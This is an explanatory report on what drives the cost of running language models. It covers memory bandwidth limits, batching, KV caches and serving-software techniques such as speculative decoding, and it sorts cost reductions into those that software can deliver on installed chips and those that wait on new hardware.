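# Hardware-limited and software-limited cuts in the cost of AI inference

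## What inference cost consists of and what limits each part

Inference is running a trained AI model to produce output. A developer pays to train a model once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Providers of language models measure this work in tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. The cost of a token depends on the model, the chips, and the software that runs the model on them. Engineers can change some of this within days, but other changes require designing a new chip or building a factory.

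### How a model produces text

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. They are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor is usually a GPU, a chip that does many multiplications at once. To handle a token, it fetches weights from HBM and multiplies with them. The slower of these two steps sets the maximum speed, which engineers call the roofline.

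Whether arithmetic or memory is the limit depends on the phase of the work. During prefill, the model reads the whole input in parallel. Each weight fetched from memory serves thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the limit. During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each fetch of the weights produces only one token per user, so the limit is memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that chipmakers have historically derived inference hardware from training systems. Such chips work well for prefill, which resembles training, but poorly for decode, which does not.

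Both phases use the KV cache, which stores intermediate results ("keys" and "values") for all the text so far. Without it, the model would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Prefill fills the cache, and each decode step then reads all of it and adds one entry. A token near the end of a long conversation therefore costs more to produce than one near the beginning.

*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, calculates how Kimi K2.6, a downloadable model with a trillion weights, would run on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. The weights fill 500 gigabytes. Each decode step reads all of them, which takes the rack a little under a millisecond whether it is serving 100 users or 800. A request with 8,000 tokens of input adds about 280 megabytes of KV cache.

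Systems therefore process many requests together in one step, and the number of requests is called the batch size. With 100 users in the batch, each user's share of the weights read per token is 5 gigabytes. With 800 users, it falls to about 0.6 gigabytes. Batching doesn't reduce the KV cache reads per user, because every user has a different conversation and the chip must read each one's cache separately.

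Large batches lower the cost per token but make each user wait longer, so the cost of a token depends on how fast it must arrive. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) measured this trade-off in *InferenceX v2*, a set of benchmarks from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. On Nvidia's B200 chips, they put the cost of running DeepSeek R1, another downloadable model, at about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second. At 125 tokens a second, 2.5 times the speed, the cost is around $4, or seven times as much. Anthropic's "fast mode" for its Claude Opus 4.6 model had similar terms, with roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, built a theoretical model of this trade-off that also includes the limits of the network between chips.

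### Who pays, and for what

Whoever runs the model pays for chips, network, buildings and electricity, either directly or by renting GPUs by the hour. The user may pay per token, pay a subscription, or pay nothing, in which case advertisers can cover the bill. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) compares an ad that sells at $25 per thousand views, or 2.5 cents a view, with an answer that costs less than a cent to produce.

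The buyer's cost for a task comes to this:

cost per task = tokens per task × (hardware cost per hour ÷ tokens produced per hour) + the seller's margin

In a hypothetical example, a server costs $40 an hour and produces 20 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $2 to produce. A task that uses 50,000 tokens therefore costs 10 cents. The seller adds 5 cents, and the buyer pays 15 cents.

If better serving software (the programs that schedule requests, manage memory and run the model on the chips) doubles the output to 40 million tokens an hour, the task costs 5 cents to serve. Then a newly trained model does the same job in 25,000 tokens, and the cost drops to 2.5 cents. Finally, the operator buys a new server that costs more, $60 an hour, but produces three times as many tokens, 120 million an hour. The cost halves again, to 1.25 cents. Together, the three improvements cut the cost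 by a factor of eight. The buyer's price may fall by much less. If the seller keeps adding 5 cents to the cost, the price falls from 15 cents to 6.25 cents, a factor of 2.4.

Input and output tokens cost different amounts, so one has to calculate their costs separately. Early in 2026 the cloud company Crusoe sold DeepSeek R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. Patel and colleagues estimated Crusoe's own costs at no more than $0.226 and $2.955, assuming fairly recent chips and the best serving methods. For a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, those figures imply a cost of about half a cent, mostly for output, and a price of about 1.6 cents, mostly for input. The estimate leaves out idle hours, which would raise the cost, and the reuse of cached input, which would lower it.

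*How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) examines whether the leading laboratories sell tokens below cost to win customers, as some buyers suspect. Wickham doubts that this is mostly true and looks for evidence in the prices of Kimi K3, a newer downloadable model. Several companies compete to host it, so their prices should give some indication of what it costs to serve a strong model.

### What moves each factor

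The number of tokens per task depends on how much the model has to read and how much reasoning it generates. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and agents reread files, fail and try again. Training can reduce all of this. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. But each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, less than the drop in tokens alone would suggest.

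Hardware cost per hour is the purchase price spread over the years of service, plus power, cooling and the building. Part of the purchase price is markup: Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, which means it sells its products for four times their cost. GPU rents also rise and fall with demand. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and GPU rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026. They can do so because token prices also depend on how many tokens a GPU produces per hour and on the seller's margin.

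The number of tokens produced per hour depends on more factors than any other part of inference cost. The hardware factors are the chip's bandwidth, its arithmetic rate and its links to other chips. The model's size and how much of it each token uses also affect output, as do the number of bits that store each weight, the batch size, the speed the seller has promised, the quality of the serving software, and the hours when the chips sit idle.

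Sellers' margin depends on competition and scarcity. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to serve a fixed model grows about 3.4 times a year, while rough proxies for token demand grow about tenfold. Epoch calls the comparison highly uncertain, but if it is roughly right, sellers could keep much of any saving as profit, at least for a while.

### Two tests for what limits a saving

These causes are better sorted by how long a good idea takes to produce savings in use, and whether more research labor would shorten that time, than by whether the work involves code or machinery. Chip design, for example, is done almost entirely on computers, but a new design saves no money until a factory has made the chip.

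A software-limited cut is a saving that new code, settings or weights can bring to users on hardware already installed. In the clearest cases it arrives within weeks, and would arrive sooner with more engineers. A hardware-limited cut requires new physical equipment before it can reach users. This takes many months or years, and much of that time is spent waiting for wafers, machines or construction after the research is finished.

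The split itself comes from a debate about something else. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, ask how AI that does AI research might speed up its own development. They separate three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods.
- In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML.
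- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips.

Davidson and colleagues then rank the three loops by delay. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improvements made after the main training run take much less. Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. They concede that the choice of three loops is "natural but somewhat arbitrary", and they list finer divisions. They study what AI can do rather than what it costs to run, but the delays are the same. For cost, it helps to split the software loop in two, making four kinds of delay, because the question about research labor has a different answer for changing a server's code than for training a new model.

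**Changing serving software** takes the least time. According to Patel and colleagues, new chips appear about once a year and new software releases about once a week. In one of their tests, AMD's engineers almost doubled the throughput of DeepSeek R1 in less than two months, on the same chips and at the same speed per user. Labor clearly helps here, and AI already does some of it. When a new release comes out, the SemiAnalysis team has Claude search the list of changes for settings that need updating, which they say works quite well, though not perfectly.

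**Training a new model** takes anything up to about three months of computing, on top of the research that precedes it.

**Designing a chip** lowers inference cost only after the chip has been manufactured and installed, and those two steps are slow by themselves. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues expected samples and small volumes of AMD's MI455X system in the second half of the year, but because of manufacturing delays they expected the first tokens from mass-produced systems only by the second quarter of 2027. A few new chips also make little difference while millions of old ones are still in service. Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories can begin printing a new design within weeks but need about a year to produce as many chips as the world already has. Adding designers would not shorten that year of production.

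**Building factories** takes years, and for now the delay comes from construction and equipment. More research might eventually produce better construction methods or robots that build faster, and Forethought expects all these delays to shrink as AI improves.

Savings that come from training a new model are a mixed case. The model is a file of weights that runs on the chips users already use, so the savings are software-limited by definition. But the training run is a fixed amount of arithmetic on a fixed number of chips, so adding researchers once it starts will not make it finish sooner. The run also ties up hardware that could be serving customers.

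Researchers can shorten the next run by finding more efficient training methods. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that a method that trains twice as efficiently can produce a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in half the time, provided the work still divides well among the chips. Labor therefore helps only indirectly, through discoveries made before the run starts. A model whose only purpose is to be cheaper will probably take less than three months to train, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation), which should take far less computing than training the large one did.

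These delays allow a rough classification of each cause of cost. The last column gives the shortest time in which each cause could change meaningfully.

| Factor | Cause | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | Instructions, tools and limits on length | Changing serving software or settings |
| Tokens per task | How concisely the model reasons | Training |
| Tokens per hour | Batch size, scheduling, idle time | Changing serving software |
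| Tokens per hour | Bits per weight | Changing serving software, sometimes with extra training |
| Tokens per hour | Size and design of the model | Training |
| Tokens per hour | Bandwidth and arithmetic rate of the chip | Designing a chip |
| Hardware cost per hour | Cost of making chips and memory | Designing a chip, or building factories |
| Hardware cost per hour | Scarcity of chips and memory | Building factories |
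| Hardware cost per hour | The chip seller's markup | None: a price can change overnight |
| Seller's margin | Competition among providers | None: a price can change overnight |

Some algorithms are only useful on hardware that does not exist yet, and Davidson and colleagues put these among the slowest parts of the software loop. Although these algorithms are software, they are hardware-limited by the definition above, no matter how quickly someone writes the code.

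### If the first human-level AI is expensive

This matters most if the first AI that can do people's jobs as well as they can is very expensive to run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that it may be, because developers increasingly improve performance by using more computation on each task. If that computation rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and the AI could at first cost more than the people it might replace. Its immediate effect would then be weaker, and policymakers and safety researchers would have some time to study it. Ord gives some evidence that costs are heading that way in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which uses data from the testing organization METR to estimate that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $350 for each hour of human work it replaced on the longest tasks it could manage,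 against $120 for a software engineer. Ord warns, however, that the prices behind the OpenAI figures were estimates and may be several times too high. Epoch AI replies that such high costs would not last, since the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year, and Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also find a rapid fall. At the fast end of that range, a job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. But part of the past decline came from better chips, and an AI trying to lower its own cost can rewrite its serving software much more easily than it can speed up the development of better chips. The early software savings would also compound to some extent, because each halving of the cost lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

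## How memory bandwidth sets a floor under cost per token

Better serving software can keep chips busier and reduce how much data they read from memory, but it cannot make that memory faster. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a lower limit on the cost per token for a given model and set of chips. Published figures for the model and chips are enough to roughly estimate this limit.

### The time of one decode step

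To turn the roofline into a formula for one decode step, one has to add fixed delays. Large models run on several chips at once, which have to stop and exchange results many times per token, and faster memory would not shorten these stops:

step time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic rate) + fixed delays

Since users share the weight reads but not the KV cache reads,

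bytes read = weights used + batch size × KV cache per request

The arithmetic comes to about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight that a token uses, plus some work on the cache. Each step produces one token per request, so

cost per token = hardware cost per second × step time ÷ batch size

If reading from memory takes longer than arithmetic, doubling the batch halves each token's share of the weight reads and the delays, as long as the batch already needs all the weights. Users don't share KV caches, so with enough users the cost per token approaches a floor set by the cost of reading one request's cache. They don't share arithmetic either, so if a token's arithmetic takes longer than reading its cache, arithmetic sets the floor instead.

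### The batch size at which arithmetic takes over

An Nvidia H100 can read up to 3.3 terabytes a second from memory and do up to 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At those rates, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes 21 milliseconds to read, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. With only one user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time. About 300 users could share each read of the weights before the arithmetic took as long as the read.

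Erdil gives the general formula for a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights for every token:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × arithmetic rate ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

Up to this batch size, an extra user costs almost nothing and slows nobody down, provided contexts are short. Beyond it, everyone waits longer and the cost per token stops falling. Storing the weights in half as many bits halves the time needed to read them, but chips that support the smaller format usually do its arithmetic twice as fast, so the batch size limit stays near 300.

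Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. Such a model divides most of its weights into blocks called experts, and each token uses only a few of them, which cuts the arithmetic per token. But different tokens use different experts, so a large batch still reads nearly all the weights. The critical batch size is therefore multiplied by the ratio of total weights to weights used per token. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, derives this in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*, and estimates a critical batch of 2,000 to 3,000 requests for DeepSeek-V3, using a ratio of 8. But DeepSeek-V3 has about 700 billion weights and uses 37 billion per token, which gives a ratio of 19 and a critical batch nearer 6,000.

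Long contexts raise the threshold further, sometimes so far that no number of requests reaches it, because each new request adds its own KV cache to read as well as more arithmetic. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculate that Llama 3 405B, a dense model from Meta, does 32 operations per byte of KV cache. The chip they model can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so with a long enough context, reading takes longer than arithmetic however many requests are batched together. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache and does more arithmetic to use it, which raises its figure to 512, close to the chip's 560. In Erdil's model, too, this design can make arithmetic the limit at long contexts.

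### GLM-5 on eight B200 chips

GLM-5 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, of which it uses 40 billion for each token (*GLM-5*, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026). In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (2026), Shan, Nishball and Quilici calculate how fast a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips could run it for a single user. Together the chips can read 64 terabytes per second. At four bits per weight, they must read about 21 gigabytes for each token, which limits them to about 3,047 tokens per second.

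That figure leaves out the KV cache and other users. SemiAnalysis lists the sizes needed to include both. In each of its 78 layers, GLM-5 stores a compressed entry of 576 numbers for every token of context, plus a small index key of 128 numbers. At each step it reads all the index keys, uses them to pick the 2,048 most relevant tokens, and reads the compressed entries for only those tokens. With one byte per number, a context of 100,000 tokens takes up 5.5 gigabytes of memory, but a step reads only 1.1 gigabytes of it. Without the index, each step would read 4.5 gigabytes.

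The share of the weights that a batch needs depends on the number of users. Each layer has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them, or one in 32. If those eight are random, a formula in Erdil's paper implies that a batch of eight users needs 22% of the experts and a batch of 64 needs 87%. The table combines these numbers. It assumes contexts of 100,000 tokens, no delays, and a B200 cost of $1.95 per chip-hour, from SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 FP8 on GLM-5*.

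| Requests in batch | Weights read (GB) | KV cache read (GB) | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 2,900 | 2,900 | $1.50 |
| 8 | 94 | 9 | 1.6 | 620 | 5,000 | $0.87 |
| 64 | 337 | 70 | 6.4 | 157 | 10,100 | $0.43 |
| 180 | 385 | 196 | 9.1 | 110 | 19,800 | $0.22 |

Batching reduces the cost per token slowly at first. Going from one user to eight cuts it by less than half, because the new users mostly need experts that the chips were not already reading from memory. Once the batch uses nearly all the experts, additional users share the same reads.

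The floor for this context length, the cost of reading 1.1 gigabytes, is about $0.07 per million tokens. The server can't reach it because its memory holds too few requests. The eight chips have 1,440 gigabytes, of which the weights take up nearly 390, and about 180 requests of this length fill most of the rest. Arithmetic takes about 5 microseconds per token at the chips' 8-bit rate, compared with 17 for reading the cache, so it would not become the limit at any batch size for requests of this length.

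Using more chips as one system lowers the cost because they share a single copy of the weights. For 64 B200s, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 2,000 requests and a cost of roughly $0.09. However, the software has to divide the cache among the chips. The serving project llm-d notes in a discussion of GLM-5.2, a later version, that the usual way of splitting a model over eight chips leaves a full copy of this kind of cache on each chip. That would cut the maximum on the server in the table from about 180 requests to about 24.

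Actual costs are far above these floors. llm-d's deployment on 64 H200 chips comes to $3.55 per million output tokens. The comparison isn't exact, because the workload was different and the H200 is an older chip. At its rental price, each byte read costs a little over twice as much as in the table. Still, the older chips explain only a small part of the gap.

### What fixed delays do

Davies and colleagues at Nvidia built the LIMINAL model to study how fast decode could become on present and future hardware. LIMINAL uses the step-time equation above. It describes a chip by its arithmetic rate, bandwidth, memory capacity and the time it needs to synchronize with other chips. It describes a language model by the data, arithmetic and synchronization it requires. The researchers then varied the number of chips, the batch size, the context length and the type of memory.

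LIMINAL's baseline chip resembles one of the two silicon dies in a B200 and reads 4 terabytes per second from memory. When serving Llama 3 405B to one user with a short context, 8 of these chips reach 86 tokens per second, 32 reach 290 and 128 reach 776. Sixteen times the bandwidth gives only nine times the speed because the chips also spend time synchronizing. LIMINAL assumes they do this three times per layer, taking 1.5 microseconds each time in large systems. Over the model's 126 layers, this adds 0.57 milliseconds per token, which is over 40% of the time per token on 128 chips. Even with infinitely fast memory, those 128 chips would reach only about 1,760 tokens per second.

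Davies and colleagues conclude that better memory is largely wasted unless synchronization takes around a microsecond or less. With newer memory and fast synchronization, they expect each user to get 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, even with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Reaching 10,000 tokens per second would require smaller models, shorter contexts or algorithms that produce more tokens in parallel.

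LIMINAL's results for mixture-of-experts models need some correction at small batch sizes. LIMINAL assumes that every step reads all of DeepSeek-V3's weights, even for a single user, and so gets 52 tokens per second on eight chips. Counting only the weights a token uses, as Shan and colleagues do for GLM-5, would give around 800. The two methods agree for large batches.

Real chips also run much slower than LIMINAL predicts. When the researchers timed one of Llama's multiplications on an H100, it took 736 microseconds, compared with a predicted 146. They attribute the gap largely to inefficient software. A more detailed simulation of a commercial chip gave speeds between 44% and 64% of LIMINAL's, depending on the language model.

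Shan and colleagues find the same problem with GLM-5. Ordinary serving software runs a model as thousands of small GPU programs, one after another, and each takes time to start and finish. That overhead matters little when a token takes 20 milliseconds, but it dominates when a token should take a third of a millisecond. The fastest software they tested, TileRT, reached about 500 tokens per second with 8-bit weights, compared with a bandwidth ceiling of about 1,500.

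Delays hardly affect the floor on cost per token, because a large batch spreads them over many tokens, just as it spreads the weight reads. They matter a great deal, though, to a customer who wants an answer quickly.

### The trade between speed and cost

For a given cost per token, Erdil's model searches for the batch size and the division of work among chips that give the highest speed. Dividing a language model among more chips leaves each chip with less to read from memory, but each exchange of results involves more chips and takes longer. Beyond some number of chips, adding more slows token generation, whatever the budget. For Llama 3 70B with 8-bit weights on H100s, Erdil puts that number at 24 chips and the top speed at 152 tokens per second.

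The cost per token rises steeply as the speed for each user approaches its maximum. In one efficient setup that Erdil calculates, eight H100s serve Llama 3.1 405B to 58 users at once, giving each user 61 tokens per second at $1.31 per million tokens. The highest calculated speed is 122 tokens per second, with 48 chips serving one user. At the same rent of $2 per chip-hour, this costs about $220 per million tokens, nearly 170 times as much for twice the speed.

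Hardly anyone would buy the fastest possible service, because a slightly slower one is so much cheaper. In LIMINAL, 128 chips can run Llama 3 70B for one user at 2,059 tokens per second. At 1,913 tokens per second per user, the same system can serve enough users to produce nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

At ordinary speeds, measurements show a gentler but still steep trade-off between speed per user and throughput per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports that each chip processes 3,641 tokens per second when each user gets 30, and 1,527 when each user gets 100. The cost per million tokens rises from $0.13 to $0.31. These costs cover both input and output tokens, with eight input tokens for every output token, so they are much lower than the cost of output alone. The loss grows at higher speeds. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues describe, a tenfold increase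 in speed per user, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's output thirtyfold, from 5,900 tokens per second to 200.

Customers pay for speed. Erdil finds that providers' actual offers fit the model if a token's value rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much.

A customer willing to wait longer for a response probably couldn't get much below the floor. Pope points out that a chip can read its entire memory in about 15 to 20 milliseconds, and a decode step has no reason to read anything twice. Once the memory is full of weights and caches, a longer step doesn't make room for more users to share the cost. A slow mode could still save something by running during idle hours, but it would still have to read each customer's cache.

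### What software can change

The installed chip sets the memory bandwidth. Software-limited cuts can come from using more of that bandwidth or from reducing the bytes and operations each token needs. Reducing the bytes and operations lowers the floor itself. For example, GLM-5's index cuts the cache reads for a context of 100,000 tokens to about a quarter, and storing the cache in fewer bits would reduce them further.

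How much a change saves depends on which part of the step it affects. Halving the bits per weight nearly halves the cost when weight reads dominate, but saves little for a large batch with long contexts, where most of the memory reads are from the cache. In Erdil's simplest model of a system spread over many chips, halving the bits makes the fastest possible token generation only about a quarter faster, because the chips still have to wait for one another.

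In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together in one step. GLM-5's report gives an average of 2.76 accepted tokens per step. A large batch requires reading nearly all the experts anyway, so one pass over the weights yields an average of 2.76 tokens per user instead of one. With a single user, the drafted tokens require reading additional experts. If each token's experts are selected independently, this extra reading cancels roughly all the savings in bytes. The user still gets tokens faster, because the tokens share the fixed delays.

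Most of the benefit of new chips for decode comes from their higher memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis compared the B200 with the H200 on GLM-5, using 8-bit weights on both. The B200 does 2.27 times as much arithmetic per second, has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and costs 1.38 times as much per hour. It should therefore produce 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar if arithmetic is the limit, or 1.21 times as many if bandwidth is. The measured figure was 1.22 times as many, at 80 tokens per second per user.

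Chipmakers have found arithmetic easier to increase than bandwidth. Ma and Patterson report that from 2012 to 2022 the arithmetic rate of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold. That comparison uses 64-bit numbers, which language models don't need. In the smaller formats they use, Pope considers the ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth fairly stable from the A100, released in 2020, to the Blackwell generation. The ratio is rising again with Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic at about 3.5 times that of the GB200, which uses Blackwell chips. Pope puts Rubin's memory bandwidth at roughly 20 terabytes a second, which is 2.5 times the GB200's.

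According to Ma and Patterson, a single stack of HBM delivered 128 gigabytes a second in 2013 and 2,048 in 2026, an increase of about 24% a year. Part of the gain in bandwidth also came from putting more stacks beside each processor. Nvidia went from four stacks per GPU in its Volta generation to eight in Rubin.

Shan and colleagues report that memory latency, the wait between asking for data and receiving the first of it, has not improved from one GPU generation to the next. Good software can hide much of this wait by requesting data before the chip needs it. This is easier in decode than in most programs because the chip reads most of the weights in the same order every time.

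## What serving software can save on chips already installed

Most serving techniques cut costs by letting more users share each read of the weights, or by not repeating work the chips have already done. None needs new equipment. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM offer most of these techniques, so an operator can often adopt one by installing an update and changing some settings.

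### Filling the batch

Early serving systems ran requests in batches and started the next batch only when every request in the current one had finished. Suppose a batch has four requests that need 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens. The batch takes 1,000 steps, so its four slots could produce 4,000 tokens, but they produce only 1,600 because the shorter requests leave their slots empty when they finish. Continuous batching lets the scheduler change the batch after every step, so a waiting request can fill an empty slot immediately. If a request is always waiting, the same chips produce 2.5 times as many tokens in the same time.

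Every request in the batch also needs room for its KV cache. The server can't know in advance how long an answer will be, so older software reserved each request an unbroken stretch of memory big enough for the longest conversation the model allowed. Software with a paged KV cache instead divides memory into small blocks, gives a request another block whenever it fills the last one, and keeps a list of where the blocks are.

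On a server with eight B200s, GLM-5's 4-bit weights leave about 1,050 gigabytes free for caches. Reserving the full 200,000 tokens of context takes 11 gigabytes per request, so about 95 requests would fill the memory. If a typical request uses only 9,000 tokens, paging makes room for about 2,000 requests.

### Reusing text the model has already read

At each step, a coding agent resends the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the record of its earlier steps. Prefix caching keeps the KV cache for this text, so prefill only processes the new text.

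The possible saving from caching is very large for agents. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a benchmark that replays real sessions from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of the typical input, leaving about 1,100 tokens to process. The arithmetic falls by a smaller percentage than the number of tokens to process, because each new token still has to be compared with the old ones, and decode takes as much work as before.

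Keeping the caches takes a lot of memory. GLM-5's cache takes 55 kilobytes per token, so one such conversation fills 7.7 gigabytes. When HBM is full, the software can move caches to the server's ordinary memory, and from there to disk. Both are slower than HBM, but fetching a long cache is often quicker than computing it again. In a test with 128 simultaneous requests from agents, llm-d raised GLM-5.2's output from 951 to 2,776 tokens per second by moving caches to ordinary memory.

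Some newer models make prefix caching harder. Most of Kimi K3's attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of an entry for every token. This saves memory, but the server can't recover a summary of the first 60,000 tokens from a summary of 100,000. vLLM therefore saves a copy of the summary every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt. If a new request matches an old one for 60,000 tokens and then differs, the model may have to reprocess tokens 32,000 to 60,000.

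### Separate chips for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode share a chip, they disrupt each other. If one user sends a long document, the chip spends a while processing it, and the other users' answers pause. Operators can prevent this by running each phase on its own chips, with a batch size and a way of splitting the model across chips that suit that phase.

The prefill chips then have to send each KV cache to the decode chips. When vLLM runs prefill and another program, TileRT, runs decode, the prefill chips write the cache over the network directly into the decode chips' memory and start on the next request while the transfer runs (vLLM, 2026).

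Separating the two phases can help even within one server. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* describes a test on eight AMD MI300X chips, four for each phase. According to a summary on the developer site daily.dev, this gave 2.5 times the "goodput" of the usual arrangement. Goodput counts only work finished within a promised time, so the chips didn't necessarily produce 2.5 times as many tokens.

The benefit of separation depends on the rest of the software. On Nvidia's chips, Patel and colleagues found that separation improved throughput at almost every speed. On AMD's MI355X, it helped only with large batches and low speeds per user, probably because the code was poorly optimized. AMD's versions of separation, expert spreading and 4-bit arithmetic worked well individually but poorly together. Multiplying the gains from each technique therefore doesn't reliably predict the total.

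### Spreading experts over many chips

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small batch wastes memory bandwidth because the chip reads each expert's weights to process only a few tokens. With 64 users, each of the 256 experts in a GLM-5 layer processes an average of two tokens per step.

Engineers can instead spread the experts over, say, 64 chips, with four experts per layer on each. If the group serves 2,048 users, each expert handles 64 tokens per step, so each read of its weights serves 32 times as many tokens as before.

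The chips must send each token's data to the right experts and back in every layer. Some experts also receive many more tokens than others, and the other chips must wait for the chips that hold these busy experts. In a post on SemiAnalysis's first set of benchmarks, Nvidia explains that TensorRT-LLM monitors the load, spreads busy experts across different chips and copies some of them.

How well this works depends on the links already installed between chips. Patel and colleagues compared B200s in eight-chip servers with GB200 racks, which link 72 chips of the same generation. At 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a chip in the servers. At 130 tokens per second per user, where batches are small enough for one server, the rack had almost no advantage.

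### Merging the GPU's programs

A running model is made up of small GPU programs called kernels. Besides causing delays, they waste bandwidth, because each kernel usually writes its result to HBM and the next one has to read it back.

Fusing kernels removes some of this traffic. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, gives an example from GLM-5.2's index, which the model uses to find relevant earlier tokens. For every new token, SGLang used to run separate kernels to normalize an index key, encode its position, round it to 8 bits and store it. Engineers merged these steps into one kernel and also combined two small matrix multiplications into one.

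Nvidia's CUDA graphs, a milder remedy, let the system launch a whole sequence of kernels with one command, but the kernels remain separate and the chip still loses its working data between them. The most thorough remedy is a persistent kernel, which contains the whole decode process and runs until the answer is complete.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses some of the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It can do this because the guessed text already exists, just as the prompt does in prefill.

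If the large model always picks its most likely token, the output is exactly the text it would have produced alone. The software keeps the guesses before the first one that differs from the large model's choice, replaces that guess with the large model's choice, and discards the later guesses.

Most services choose tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so the rule has to preserve them. If the draft model gives a guessed token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the software accepts the guess with probability p ÷ q, or always if p is larger than q. If it rejects the guess, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which p is larger than q, with probability proportional to p − q.

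For example, the draft model might give "cat" a 60% probability and "dog" 40%, while the large model gives them 30% and 70%. The software accepts half of the draft model's "cat" guesses, so "cat" appears 30% of the time. It replaces the other half with "dog" and keeps every "dog" guess, so "dog" appears 70% of the time (30% + 40%).

This works for any number of possible tokens. Accepted guesses produce each token with a probability equal to the smaller of p and q. Since both models' probabilities add up to one, the total chance of a rejection equals the total shortfall, and the replacements fill each shortfall exactly:

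probability of a token = min(p, q) + (p − min(p, q)) = p

A bad draft model therefore makes the system slower but doesn't make the answers worse. In practice, tiny rounding differences can change a token, because chips may add numbers in a different order when they check several tokens together. An operator could also gain speed by accepting draft tokens that narrowly fail the check, which would change the output.

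GLM-5 and many other recent models come with extra layers trained to do the drafting, a method called multi-token prediction (MTP). SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Speculative Decoding* compares GLM-5 with and without MTP on B200s at 8-bit precision. At 55 tokens per second per user, MTP raised each chip's throughput from 520 to 1,249 tokens per second and cut the cost per million tokens from $1.05 to $0.43. Each step yields several tokens, so steps can take longer without slowing the user down, which allows a larger batch.

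llm-d found an even larger effect with GLM-5.2 on 32 GPUs. Without MTP, they could serve 16 requests at 30 tokens per second or more, producing 561 tokens per second in total. With MTP, they served 128 requests and produced 5,647. The tenfold gain depends partly on where llm-d set the minimum speed. Without MTP, 16 requests got about 35 tokens per second each, so a somewhat lower minimum would have allowed a larger batch.

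Speculative decoding can reduce throughput when batches are very large, because the chip's arithmetic units are no longer idle and checking wrong guesses takes time from other users.

### Gains over time on the same hardware

SemiAnalysis repeats its InferenceX tests as new software appears, so readers can follow one chip's performance over time. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, allows similar comparisons between rounds. In the 2025 round, v5.1, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack produced 2,907 tokens per second per chip on DeepSeek-R1's server test. Six months later, in v6.0, the cloud company Nebius reached 8,064 on the same kind of rack, or 2.77 times as many, according to Nvidia. An earlier Nvidia post confirms that the first result came from 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, so both used the same hardware. The totals are official MLPerf results, but Nvidia calculated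 the per-chip figures.

The table lists other gains, including one Nvidia claims for work that needs fast responses. Nvidia sells the chips, and its "up to" figures describe the best cases.

| Hardware | Model or test | Period | Throughput gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
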